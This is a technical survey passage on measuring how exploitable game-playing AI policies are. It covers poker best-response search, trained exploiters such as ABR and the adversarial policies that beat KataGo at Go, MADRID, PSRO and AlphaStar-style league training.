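The value of the 10-blind bet is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 10) = 10, so the search makes that bet. The larger bet makes the policy fold more often, but most of the hands it still calls with beat the search's hand.

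### Why the result is a lower bound

The formula assumes that neither player will bet again, which is often wrong. This error affects the estimate only through the search's choice of moves, because the estimate comes from the chips the search wins over thousands of complete hands, in which the policy can still raise. No strategy wins more on average than a best response, so poor moves make the estimate too low, and it can be too high only through luck in the sampled hands.

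If the search loses on average, the lower bound is zero, because exploitability is never negative.

The search needs the policy's action probabilities for every pair of cards it might hold, so it can't be used on human players or on programs that reveal only their moves. It can also be slow. With n possible bet sizes, a hand played against the search can take up to 1,326n + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary hand. The factor falls to about n + 1 for programs that compute their strategy for all card pairs at once, as many advanced ones do.

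### Checking the search against a known answer

A policy that always calls is simple enough to analyse by hand. Its best opponent waits until all five shared cards are visible, then bets everything if its chance of winning is above 50%. This happens in about half of all hands, and the opponent wins about three-quarters of those bets. With 200 big blinds each, the standard amount in competitions, the average profit is

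½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds a hand

Lisý and Bowling ran the search against this policy, allowing pot-sized and all-in bets. The search won 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet in every round, 49 when it could only check or call before the last two rounds, and the full 50 when it could bet only in the last round.

Waiting helps because the search otherwise bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%. Suppose its chance is 55% now, and the remaining cards will change this to either 90% or 20%, with equal probability. Betting 200 big blinds immediately earns 20 on average, while waiting and betting only if the chance rises to 90% earns about 80.

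### What the search won from the 2016 programs

In the no-limit event of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the margin in every match between the top three programs was less than 24 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per game). Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, which finished second, and Act1, which finished third. The developers of the winning program could not take part before the paper's deadline. Lisý and Bowling also tested the 2013 and 2014 no-limit versions of Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta.

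The table shows the search's winnings in mbb/g over 50,000 deals, each played from both seats. Where the search could not bet in the early rounds, it always checked or called in those rounds. The 56 bet sizes run from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus all-in. The 95% margins of error are between 37 and 152.

| Bets allowed | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
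|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized, all-in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 sizes | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Every row gives a lower bound, so the highest number in each column is the tightest. The four competition programs could lose at least 3.3 to 5.1 big blinds a hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The gaps between the top programs' match results were less than 1% of what the search won from them.

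Slumbot finished above Act1 in the competition, but the search won more from Slumbot than from Act1. This suggests that Act1 was less exploitable, though a better search might find larger weaknesses in Act1 than in Slumbot.

### Grouping cards and limiting bets

Like the earlier limit hold'em programs, all four competition programs used counterfactual regret minimisation to solve a simplified game. This game grouped similar hands and also allowed only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling note that recent programs had come close to equilibrium in their simplified games, so most of the weakness must come from the simplification.

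To separate the two kinds of simplification, they restricted the search to bets that Hyperborean's simplified game already contained. The search still won 4,743 mbb/g from the 2013 version and 4,789 mbb/g from the 2014 version. Since Hyperborean had prepared for all of these bets, its losses came from grouping cards. Allowing the search other bet sizes raised its winnings by about 7% against the 2013 version and not at all against the 2014 version.

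Full Cards, in the last column of the table, is an experimental program that doesn't group cards. Its strategy takes up almost two terabytes even though its only bets are pot-sized and all-in and it plays with 100 big blinds instead of 200. When the search used the same bets, it lost 536 mbb/g, whereas an exact best response limited to those bets would have won 90.

The search won 2,403 mbb/g from Full Cards when it could use other bet sizes. Full Cards replaces any bet size it doesn't include with the closest one it does. If it treats a large bet as a smaller one, it calls with hands that are too weak for the actual bet, and an opponent can profit by betting large with strong hands. Choosing randomly between nearby included sizes reduced the loss only to about 1,981 mbb/g.

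Grouping cards was therefore Hyperborean's main weakness, but severely limiting the bet sizes can also cost more than two big blinds a hand. A program with limited storage has to balance finer card groups against more bet sizes.

### How the search can miss weaknesses

Having more options never makes a best response worse, because it can ignore any that don't help. Timbers and colleagues point out that this isn't true of the search. Against Hyperborean 2014, the search won 721 mbb/g when it could only fold, check or call, but 574 when it could also use 56 bet sizes in every round. When it could use those sizes in only the last two rounds, it won 4,675. Large early bets make the policy fold before it has put much money in the pot. Testers therefore have to try several settings and keep the highest result.

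The assumption that both players check to the end also suits some opponents better than others. Timbers and colleagues measured how much of the exact exploitability the search found in three simple policies.

| Tested policy | Found by the search | Found by a trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always calls | 99.1% | 69% |
| Plays at random | 64.6% | 98.9% |

The paper's text calls the game no-limit hold'em, but the table's heading and the small sums involved fit limit hold'em. A policy that always calls behaves almost exactly as the search assumes. Beating the random policy requires planning several bets ahead, which the search never does. The trained opponent uses reinforcement learning instead of a hand-written rule, so researchers can also apply it to other games.

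### DeepStack and later programs

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) describes a program that largely avoids both kinds of simplification. At each turn, the program computes a strategy for the current situation rather than looking up a stored one. It starts from the exact bets so far and uses neural networks to estimate the value of positions further ahead. It played 44,852 hands against 33 professional players and won about 486 mbb/g after a correction for luck.

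Moravčík and colleagues ran the search against DeepStack with four settings, and the search lost every time, by between 383 and 775 mbb/g. One setting concentrated its bets in the second round, where DeepStack depends most on its neural networks. Full Cards had also beaten the search in some settings, but it lost heavily once the search used unfamiliar bets. DeepStack won even when the search could choose among 56 bet sizes, which is good evidence that it lacks the weaknesses the search found in earlier programs. The researchers say this does not prove that DeepStack has no flaws, and that finding them would take a more sophisticated search.

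Self-play programs have since passed the same test. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *OpenHoldem*, trained an agent for three days against its best earlier versions on one computer with eight graphics processors. ReBeL, from *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), also searches during play. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a policy for four days on a single graphics processor. The policy can bet any amount and does not search during play.

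| Program | Match result (mbb/g) | Result of the search (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2017 | Won 486 from professionals | Lost 383 to 775 |
| OpenHoldem self-play agent, 2020 | Won 111 from Slumbot | Lost 336 |
| ReBeL, 2020 | Won 45 from Slumbot | Lost 881 |
| Kubíček and colleagues' policy, 2026 | Won 13.5 ± 36.7 from Slumbot | Lost 1,623 |

All four results give the same lower bound, zero, so the last column does not rank the programs by exploitability. A larger loss shows only that the search played worse. Against the 2026 policy, the search lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand, so it was far from a best response.

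The 2026 test also used only one setting, with pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds. Full Cards beat the search in that setting too, despite being highly exploitable with other bet sizes. Kubíček and colleagues' policy is less likely to have that weakness because it trained with a wide range of bet sizes, but the test does not rule it out.

The match results, however, showed no clear difference in strength between the policy and Slumbot over 900,000 hands. The 2016 version of Slumbot lost about 4,020 mbb/g to the search in the same setting. The two may therefore play each other evenly yet differ greatly in exploitability.

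### Current tests rely mostly on matches

In 2026, researchers often evaluate new poker programs by playing them against one strong opponent. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic et al., 2026) made such an opponent, GTO Wizard AI, available online. The program had beaten Slumbot by 194 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The benchmark uses AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from each result without biasing the average, so testers need only about a tenth as many hands. Each language model tested played 5,000 hands, and the best lost 160 mbb/g.

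GTO Wizard AI plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponents. Provost and colleagues explain that it therefore punishes a player for choosing actions that an equilibrium policy would never take, but not for choosing reasonable actions with the wrong frequency. For example, they found that GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards were dealt only with its very best hands. An observant opponent could notice this and fold, but GTO Wizard AI would not change its play.

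Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, used the benchmark to test language models that received advice from a library of expert-written poker rules. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost 57 ± 21 mbb/g instead of 132 ± 25, and they point out that Slumbot had lost 194. This is strong evidence that the rules improved the model's play against a near-equilibrium opponent, but it is little evidence about exploitability, since Slumbot also looked strong in matches while losing several big blinds a hand to the search. The rules are also public, so an opponent could study them for predictable habits.

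Running the search on a language model would be expensive. Provost and colleagues paid about $1,915 for GPT-5.4 to play 5,000 hands, or 38 cents a hand. With two bet sizes, the search could need up to 2,653 times as much computation, or about $1,000 a hand at that rate. The model also returns a single action, so the tester would have to repeat each query many times to estimate the probability of each action.

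In small games, exploitability can be calculated exactly instead of estimated. For Kuhn poker, Murgoci and colleagues calculated how much a best response could win from each of the flawed players, then reported their network's winnings as a share of that maximum.

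## Training an opponent to find a policy's weaknesses

Lisý and Bowling's search chooses its moves with a rule about poker hands, so it doesn't work for Go or StarCraft. A more general approach is to freeze the tested policy and train a second program, the *exploiter*, to beat it. The exploiter's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, as the search's were.

### Why a frozen opponent is easier to learn against

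Self-play is difficult partly because the opponent changes whenever the learner does. A frozen policy doesn't change, so the exploiter can treat its moves as chance events, as the exact calculation does. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, write this out as follows. Let σ(b | s) be the probability that the tested policy plays b in position s. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves to position s′ when the exploiter plays a and the tested policy plays b, and let r(s, a, b) be the exploiter's reward. Averaging over the tested policy's action gives

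P_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

r_σ(s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

When the policy is held fixed, the probabilities of the next position and reward depend only on the current position and the exploiter's action, so finding the best response is a single-agent learning problem. For example, against a policy that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, the average rewards for playing rock, paper and scissors are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. The learner only has to discover that paper has the highest average reward.

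The exploiter can't get caught in a cycle, because the policy it trains against is fixed. It also doesn't need to randomise, because some policy that takes a fixed action in each information state does at least as well as any mixture. It can still fall short of the best response if it runs out of training time or never finds the weakness.

### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues call their version of this idea *approximate best response* (ABR). ABR's search and training methods come from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play. The exploiter does the following on each of its turns in a game with hidden information.

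1. From the tested policy's action probabilities, calculate how likely each hidden state is, given everything the tested policy has done so far. This is the same use of Bayes' rule as in the poker search.
2. Draw one hidden state at random from that distribution.
3. Play out an imagined continuation. The tested policy's own probabilities supply its moves, while the exploiter's policy network and the results of earlier continuations guide the exploiter's moves.
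4. When the continuation reaches a position that the search hasn't seen, score it with the exploiter's value network, or with the real result if the game is over. Add the score to the average for each information state along the way.
5. Repeat this several hundred times, then choose an action according to how often the search tried each one.

Training then adjusts the policy network to predict how often the search tried each action, and the value network to predict the result of the game. The improved networks guide the next search. After training, the testers play the exploiter against the tested policy in both seats and add up its winnings, which gives a lower bound on NashConv.

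The second step prevents the exploiter from using the opponent's hidden cards. If the search always started from the real cards, the exploiter would act as if it could see them, like the carelessly written program in the Kuhn poker example. It might then win more than any legitimate opponent could, so its winnings would no longer be a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

### How much it finds when the answer is known

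In small games, Timbers and colleagues could compare the exploiter's winnings with the exact value. One version of the exploiter stored its estimates in a table with an entry for every situation, and the other used neural networks. They tested a player that moves at random and the A2C policies that had lost to a near-perfect opponent in the same games.

| Game | Tested policy | Exploiter | NashConv found | True NashConv | Share found |
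|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | Random | Table | 1.52 | 1.56 | 97% |
| Liar's dice | Random | Network | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94% |
| Liar's dice | A2C | Network | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |
| Leduc hold'em | Random | Table | 4.72 | 4.74 | 99.6% |
| Leduc hold'em | Random | Network | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
| Leduc hold'em | A2C | Network | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |

The near-perfect opponent had won only 30% of the possible amount from the Leduc A2C policy, while an opponent trained against that policy won about three times as much. Even in a game with 936 information states, the trained networks fell up to 14% short of the possible amount, and in a large game nobody can check how large the shortfall is.

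In hold'em, the trained exploiter found more exploitability than the poker search did in a player that moves at random, but less in one that always calls. A tester with the resources for both should run both and keep the higher figure, because each is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

Timbers and colleagues found that the number of imagined continuations had a "massive impact" on the results, while the network's design and most other settings made little difference. The method also needs a lot of computation. In Leduc, calculating an exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while ABR takes 150 seconds. For chess and Go, they ran ABR for a day, using 64 of Google's machine-learning chips to play games and four more to train the networks. ABR therefore makes sense only where an exact calculation is infeasible. Its first step also requires a list of every possible hidden state,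 which is manageable for the 1,326 hands of hold'em but not for games that hide much more.

### Learning to beat a strong Go program

Go has no hidden information, so the exploiter doesn't need to sample hidden states. The main difficulty is that an exploiter that has just started training never wins against a strong program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by changing AlphaZero-style training in several ways. The resulting exploiter won most games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

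A self-play program can learn from the moves of both sides because it plays both. Wang and colleagues trained the exploiter only on positions where it was the exploiter's turn. Training on the other positions would have taught it to imitate its opponent, KataGo.

They also changed how the search predicts the opponent's replies. AlphaZero predicts them with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. An exploiter that did this would prepare for an opponent that plays like the exploiter, and would overlook a trap that only KataGo falls into. The modified search is *adversarial Monte Carlo tree search* (A-MCTS). On the exploiter's turns it works much as usual, and extends whichever move c has the highest value of

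V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here x is the current position, V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions searched after c, and p(c) is the probability that the exploiter's policy network gives to c. S is the number of positions searched so far from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. Suppose α is 1 and S(x) is 101. A move with an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.5 and 80 searched positions scores 0.61. A move with an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.4 and 20 searched positions scores 0.64, so the search tries the second move next because it has explored that move less. The averages and counts leave out unfinished positions where it is KataGo's turn.

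Wang and colleagues tried two main ways of predicting KataGo's replies during the exploiter's search. The *sample* variant, A-MCTS-S, draws a move from KataGo's raw policy network. This takes little compute and is almost exact if KataGo plays without searching, but it underestimates KataGo when KataGo does search. The *recursive* variant, A-MCTS-R, runs KataGo's own search at each position where it is KataGo's turn. This predicts replies much better, but it multiplies the compute by KataGo's number of *visits*, the positions that a program examines before each move. With 600 visits for the exploiter and 4,096 for KataGo, one exploiter move could take over two million network evaluations.

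The choice between the sample and recursive variants can matter a great deal. An early exploiter trained only against KataGo without search won 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits when it used the sample variant, and 88% when it used the recursive variant. A later exploiter, trained against KataGo with search, did so well with the sample variant that the recursive variant brought no improvement at up to 128 visits.

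To give the exploiter games it could win, Wang and colleagues used a *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly strong opponents. They could do this because KataGo's developers publish checkpoints from its whole training history. The exploiter started with random weights against an early, small KataGo network that played without search, and it moved to a harder opponent each time its win rate passed a threshold. The first 11 of the 28 stages used successively later networks, and the other 17 kept the final network but raised its search from 2 visits to 131,072. The threshold was a 50% win rate until the opponent reached 2 visits, and 75% from then on.

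KataGo's training method also helped the exploiter learn from games it lost, because the method trains networks to predict details such as which player will own each point of the board.

### Cheaper exploiters

Many testers leave out the search and train an opponent against the frozen policy with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested Solly this way, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Each player holds a few private digits, and players take turns raising the bid on how often some digit appears across all hands. If the others challenge a bid, the bidder wins one unit from each of them if the bid was right and loses one to each if it was wrong.

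The exploiters were *deep Q-networks* (DQN), which learn to estimate how much each action will earn and then take the action with the highest estimate. Dewey and colleagues trained a separate exploiter for each seat for a million steps against a series of Solly's checkpoints. In the three-player version, one exploiter faced two copies of Solly. It averaged about 1.0 unit a round against a checkpoint with only 10,000 training steps, and about 0.25 against later ones. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round.

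This is evidence that Solly's self-play training helped against an opponent trained to beat it, which a rising win rate against old checkpoints would not show. But the score may also have fallen because later checkpoints had weaknesses that were just as serious but too subtle for a small network to find in a million steps. Dewey and colleagues also tried a network with layers four times as large, and it won no more. The network's size was therefore probably not what limited the opponent, though the training time or the algorithm could have been. The test also covers only one hostile player at a time, so it does not show how much two opponents working together could win.

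In the two-player version, an exploiter won 12 ± 3 units per 100 hands from Solly. Expert human players had won 4 ± 10 units over just 100 hands. Only the exploiter's result is large enough, relative to its uncertainty, to show that Solly has a weakness.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis, Zihan Ding (2026) used the policy-gradient method PPO to train exploiters against policies for the video game Street Fighter. The policies came from five training methods, including fictitious self-play, and the exploiters won 88% to 100% of matches against all of them. In a game with equal sides, an exploiter that found no weakness would win about 50%. People could also beat the policies fairly consistently with a simple mix of blocking and well-timed low kicks, which makes it less likely that the exploiters had merely found a quirk of the simulator.

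### Searching for bad positions instead

Training an exploiter produces an opponent, but a tester may care more about which situations the policy handles badly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri et al., 2024) presents MADRID, a method that searches for these situations directly. Samvelyan and colleagues applied it to TiZero, which trained for 45 days, largely by self-play, to control a full football team in a simulator.

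MADRID changes the starting positions of the players and the ball instead of training a network. It compares TiZero with 51 *reference policies*, of which 48 are TiZero's own checkpoints and three are scripted policies that come with the simulator. The search divides the pitch into 160 areas and works as follows.

1. For each reference policy, fill some of the areas with random starting positions, according to where the ball is.
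2. Pick a stored position and its reference policy, and move the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. From the new position, play the reference policy against TiZero, and then TiZero against itself. Each short game ends at the first goal or after 128 steps, and scores 1, 0 or −1.
4. Subtract TiZero's score against itself from the reference policy's score against TiZero, and average this over four repetitions. The result is an estimate of *regret*, how much better TiZero could have done from that position.
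5. Store the position if its regret is higher than that of the one already stored for the same area and reference policy. Return to step 2.

On random positions, the estimated regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero was better overall than the reference policies. On the positions that MADRID found, the reference policy scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. In the recordings, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal for no apparent reason, and failed to tackle an opponent who walked slowly with the ball. A tester would learn little about such errors from a win rate.

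The method has limits as a measure of robustness. A stored position may never arise in a real match, so high regret there does not give a lower bound on exploitability in the full game. The search also keeps the highest of many four-game averages, so some stored positions probably scored high by luck. Most of the reference policies are checkpoints of the same program and may share its weaknesses.

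### When the exploiter finds nothing

A failed search could mean, among other things, that the policy is hard to exploit or that the exploiter never learned to play. Timbers and colleagues ran into this problem in chess, where their exploiter learned to beat an AlphaZero-style program that had trained for 50,000 batches of data, but not one that had trained for 100,000 or more. Repeat runs gave similar results, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

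They suspect that the exploiter never won a game against the stronger checkpoints. If every game is a loss, the learner gets no signal about which moves were better. The exploiter's failure is therefore weak evidence about how exploitable the program was. The fully trained program could beat the off-the-shelf chess engine Stockfish only up to level 5, and its network without search could not beat even level 0. Matches against Stockfish were therefore more informative than the trained exploiter.

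Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the exploiter's networks on games that the tested program plays against itself, so that the exploiter starts with some skill at chess. Another remedy is a curriculum. The 2022 version of ABR uses one that gradually increases the tested program's search.

An exploiter's failure can sometimes be evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained exploiters in Simple Push, a small game in which one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other must work it out. The exploiters found no weakness in the standard game, but they succeeded when the players could also send each other one of 50 symbols, which had no effect on movement. One explanation is that extra inputs give an opponent more ways to confuse a network. If so, the self-play policy in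 the standard game may have been harder to exploit.

Some checks help to tell the two explanations apart. The tester can check whether the exploiter ever won during training, and whether the same code can beat a policy with a known weakness. In the chess experiment, the 50,000-batch checkpoint served as that weaker policy, and beating it showed that the method could work in chess. The tester can also play the policy against strong existing programs. If any of them beats it, the policy has a weakness that the exploiter didn't find.

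### What to report with the result

An exploiter's win rate is hard to interpret without its training budget. A *budget curve* shows both by plotting win rate against the amount of training. Wang and colleagues' exploiter won 65% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits after using 4.7% as much computation as KataGo's own training, 94% after 7.6% and 96% after 14.0%. If the curve is still rising when training stops, the true exploitability is probably higher than the last point. A flat curve suggests that more training of the same kind won't help, though another method might.

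The number of training games can greatly understate the computation needed to find a weakness. The same exploiter used 14% of KataGo's training computation but less than 2% as many games, because each game late in the curriculum required KataGo to search a great many positions.

Exploiters also vary from run to run. Czempin and Gleave trained five policies per method from different seeds and attacked each with three exploiters. Some of the self-play policies for laser tag were easy to exploit and others were hard. For a single policy, the tester should use the strongest exploiter's result, because every exploiter gives a valid lower bound on exploitability. To compare two training methods, the tester should average over several policies per method, because any one policy may be unusually weak or strong.

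Evaluators can vary the learning algorithm as well as the seed. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies games with many agents, trains three exploiters with different algorithms against each policy and reports the highest score. The two weaker exploiters earned at least 94% as much as the strongest in every game. This makes it less likely that one algorithm failed, but all three could still have missed the same weakness.

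An exploiter can also get worse with further training. In laser tag, the exploiters' average reward fell after about 20 million steps. It is therefore better to keep the best checkpoint than the last, and then to measure its reward in new games.

Finally, a report should state what access the exploiter had to the tested policy.

| What the tester has | What it makes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
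| The frozen policy as an opponent | Standard reinforcement learning | The DQN exploiters of Dewey and colleagues |
| The policy's output in any position | A search that predicts its replies | ABR and A-MCTS-S |
| Earlier checkpoints | A curriculum of rising strength | The Go exploiter of Wang and colleagues |
| The network's weights | Fine-tuning a copy to predict its moves | A variant that Wang and colleagues propose, A-MCTS-VM |

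The term "gray-box" (or "grey-box") can refer to different levels of access. Czempin and Gleave use it for an exploiter that can train against the frozen policy, while Wang and colleagues use it for one that can also query the policy's network in any position. A policy that resists the first kind of exploiter might not resist the second.

Wang and colleagues also recommend playing the exploiter against a weaker program that the tested policy beats. If the exploiter loses, it has found a specific weakness in the tested policy that ordinary strength ratings miss. If it wins, it may just be a stronger player. In both cases, its winnings against the tested policy are a valid lower bound on exploitability.

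### Training against a growing pool of exploiters

Developers can also use exploiters to improve a policy, but one exploiter is not enough. Czempin and Gleave describe an earlier experiment in which Gleave and others retrained a policy against a finished exploiter. The policy learned to beat that exploiter but lost to a new one trained in the same way. It also did worse than before against an ordinary opponent.

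*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced, repeats the process and keeps all the exploiters.

1. Give each player a pool containing a single policy, such as one that moves at random.
2. Play every policy in one pool against every policy in the other, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Compute a mixture over each pool, for instance the Nash equilibrium of the table. Nash averaging uses the same kind of equilibrium to rate policies.
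4. For each player, train an exploiter against opponents drawn at random from the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new exploiters to the pools, play the missing matches, and return to step 3.

The output is the final mixture. To use it, a player draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each game.

In rock-paper-scissors with rock as the only starting policy, the first exploiter plays paper. The pool's equilibrium is then to play paper every time, so the next exploiter plays scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no further exploiter can beat it on average.

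The mixing rule in step 3 determines which algorithm this is. Putting all the weight on the newest policy produces the endless cycle shown in the rock-paper-scissors table at the start. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle, an older method. Lanctot and colleagues also gave every policy in the pool a small minimum probability. Without that minimum, new exploiters would prepare only for the policies in one equilibrium and might play badly in situations those policies never reach.

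PSRO measures exploitability as it trains, because the winnings of the newest exploiters are a lower bound on how much an opponent can win from the current mixture. Like any measurement that relies on a trained exploiter, this one can be too low. If the new exploiters learn badly, the mixture looks safer than it is, and training may stop too early.

More rounds do not always make the mixture less exploitable. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three strategies. The payoffs below are to the player who chooses the row, and they reproduce the paper's figures.

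| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If both pools contain only A, the best response is B, which wins 1, so exploitability is 1. After B joins the pools, the equilibrium of the small table is always B, because B beats A. But C wins 2 against B, so exploitability rises to 2. It falls to zero only in the next round, when C joins. In a large game, developers stop long before the process finishes, and they may stop just after such a rise.

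To fix this, McAleer and colleagues choose the mixture that does best against its strongest possible opponent, including opponents that use strategies outside the pool. In the example, playing A two-thirds of the time and B one-third limits any opponent to winning 2/3. For large games, they approximate this mixture by adjusting it while the exploiter trains against it. In their experiments on games such as Leduc hold'em and liar's dice, exploitability was lower than with standard PSRO and fell more steadily.

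The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Each round requires a full training run for every player, and a table for n players with K policies each has Kⁿ cells. Bighashdel and colleagues reduce the training computation by recording one set of games among the current mixtures and training all the new exploiters from it. An exploiter that learns only from recorded games can miss a winning reply that no player tried, so the researchers make the players deviate at random during the recorded games.

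### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar's developers also included exploiters in the training pool, which they called a league. Ding describes three types of agent in it.

- *Main agents* train against themselves and all the past versions saved in the league.
- *Main exploiters* train only to beat the main agents, so they look for weaknesses in the current best policies.
- *League exploiters* train against all the past versions in the league, so they look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

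In league training, saved copies of the exploiters join the pool, and the main agents then have to learn to beat them. PSRO also adds exploiters to a pool, but it trains each new one from scratch against a frozen mixture of policies from the pool, while the league keeps its main agents training throughout.

Ding compared a small league with simpler methods in Street Fighter, using the same character for both players. Each method trained separate policies for the left and right sides of the screen. Independent PPO, where each side learns against the other's latest version, is the closest to naive self-play. The ratings come from matches among the best policies of all the methods and the game's built-in opponents. The last column shows how often a newly trained PPO exploiter beat each method's highest-rated policy.

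| Training method | Training steps (millions, left / right) | Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

League training raised the left player's rating by 600 points compared with independent PPO, but a new exploiter still beat it 94% of the time, compared with 96% for independent PPO, a difference within the variation between runs. Most of the gain therefore appeared only against the other policies in the table. The main exploiters did find weaknesses during league training, and at one stage one of them beat every saved version of the main agent it was targeting.

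The league ran for about 14 times as many steps as independent PPO, so its higher rating may come partly from longer training. Ding's league was also far smaller than AlphaStar's, and a larger one might have covered more weaknesses. The win rates are all so close to 100% that they leave little room for differences between methods. Ding trained the exploiters until they stopped improving but did not report how long each took, so a league policy might have been much harder to exploit than the figures suggest.

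### Counting the steps needed to exploit a policy

Czempin and Gleave measured this difficulty by counting the training steps an exploiter needs before it starts to win. They compared ordinary self-play with *population-based* training, in which one main policy trains against many opponents that differ only in their random seeds. Training alternates between the opponents and the main policy, with the other side frozen, so each opponent acts as an exploiter.

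In laser tag, the tested policies trained for 25 million steps and the exploiters for up to 50 million. Exploiters needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat the self-play policies. They generally needed more against policies trained with 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents, and the number tended to rise with population size, although the results were noisy. In Simple Push with the communication channel, exploiters had scored nearly twice as much against self-play policies as self-play players did in the same role. Against population-trained policies, they no longer beat the self-play players' score. Training with more than two opponents brought no significant further improvement.

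Every opponent trained for as many steps as the main policy, so training with 80 opponents took 81 times as many steps in total as self-play. Czempin and Gleave gave the main policy the same number of steps in both methods, but did not equalize total computation. Their experiments therefore show that a wider set of opponents made the policy harder to exploit, but not that it was the best use of that much computation.

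## Superhuman Go programs tested against trained exploiters

KataGo, a Go program that David Wu released in 2019, learned by self-play, and many professional players use it to practise and analyse their games. Wang and colleagues tested the strongest network available in 2022. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and is stronger than any person with more than about 128 search visits per move. At 512 visits, they put its Elo rating at about 4,500, against 3,845 for the top-ranked human. These estimates chain results between several programs, so they assume that strength is transitive. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses described below in the three years before their team trained an opponent to look for them.

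In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores the points that their stones occupy or surround, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, so there are no draws.

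### Winning by passing

Wang and colleagues first trained an exploiter against KataGo playing without search. The exploiter won 1,047 of 1,048 games and took 0.13% as much computation to train as KataGo did.

The exploiter secures one corner and scatters stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. Those stones could not survive if play continued, so KataGo's network rates the game as won and KataGo passes. The exploiter then passes too, which ends the game. Under the rules of these matches, nobody removes doomed stones before scoring, so KataGo gets no points for the empty areas that contain them, and it loses. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. In the other three, it kept playing and won. After KataGo's final move, its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and on average predicted a win by about 135 points, but the exploiter's pass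 then ended the game with KataGo losing by about 86.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own completely safe territory. The patched version won all 1,000 of its games against the same exploiter. It was almost as strong as the original, winning about 46% of 1,000 games against it both without search and with 2,048 visits. But the patch created a weakness in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another exploiter learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched version, though it lost to the original.

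Very simple opponents could also exploit KataGo's passing. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that places stones on random legal points and passes when passing would win. A KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to it.

### Is the passing exploit a technicality?

At the end of the game, human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them and declare KataGo the winner. Many Go players therefore argued that the exploiter had taken advantage of the scoring rules rather than a weakness in the program.

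Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its training games used many rule variants, and the variant in these matches was the most common or tied for most common. The network also receives the current rules as an input, and the researchers had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. A commenter in a LessWrong thread about the first version of the work gives a similar explanation, that KataGo had not learned to recognise at a glance every position where passing is dangerous.

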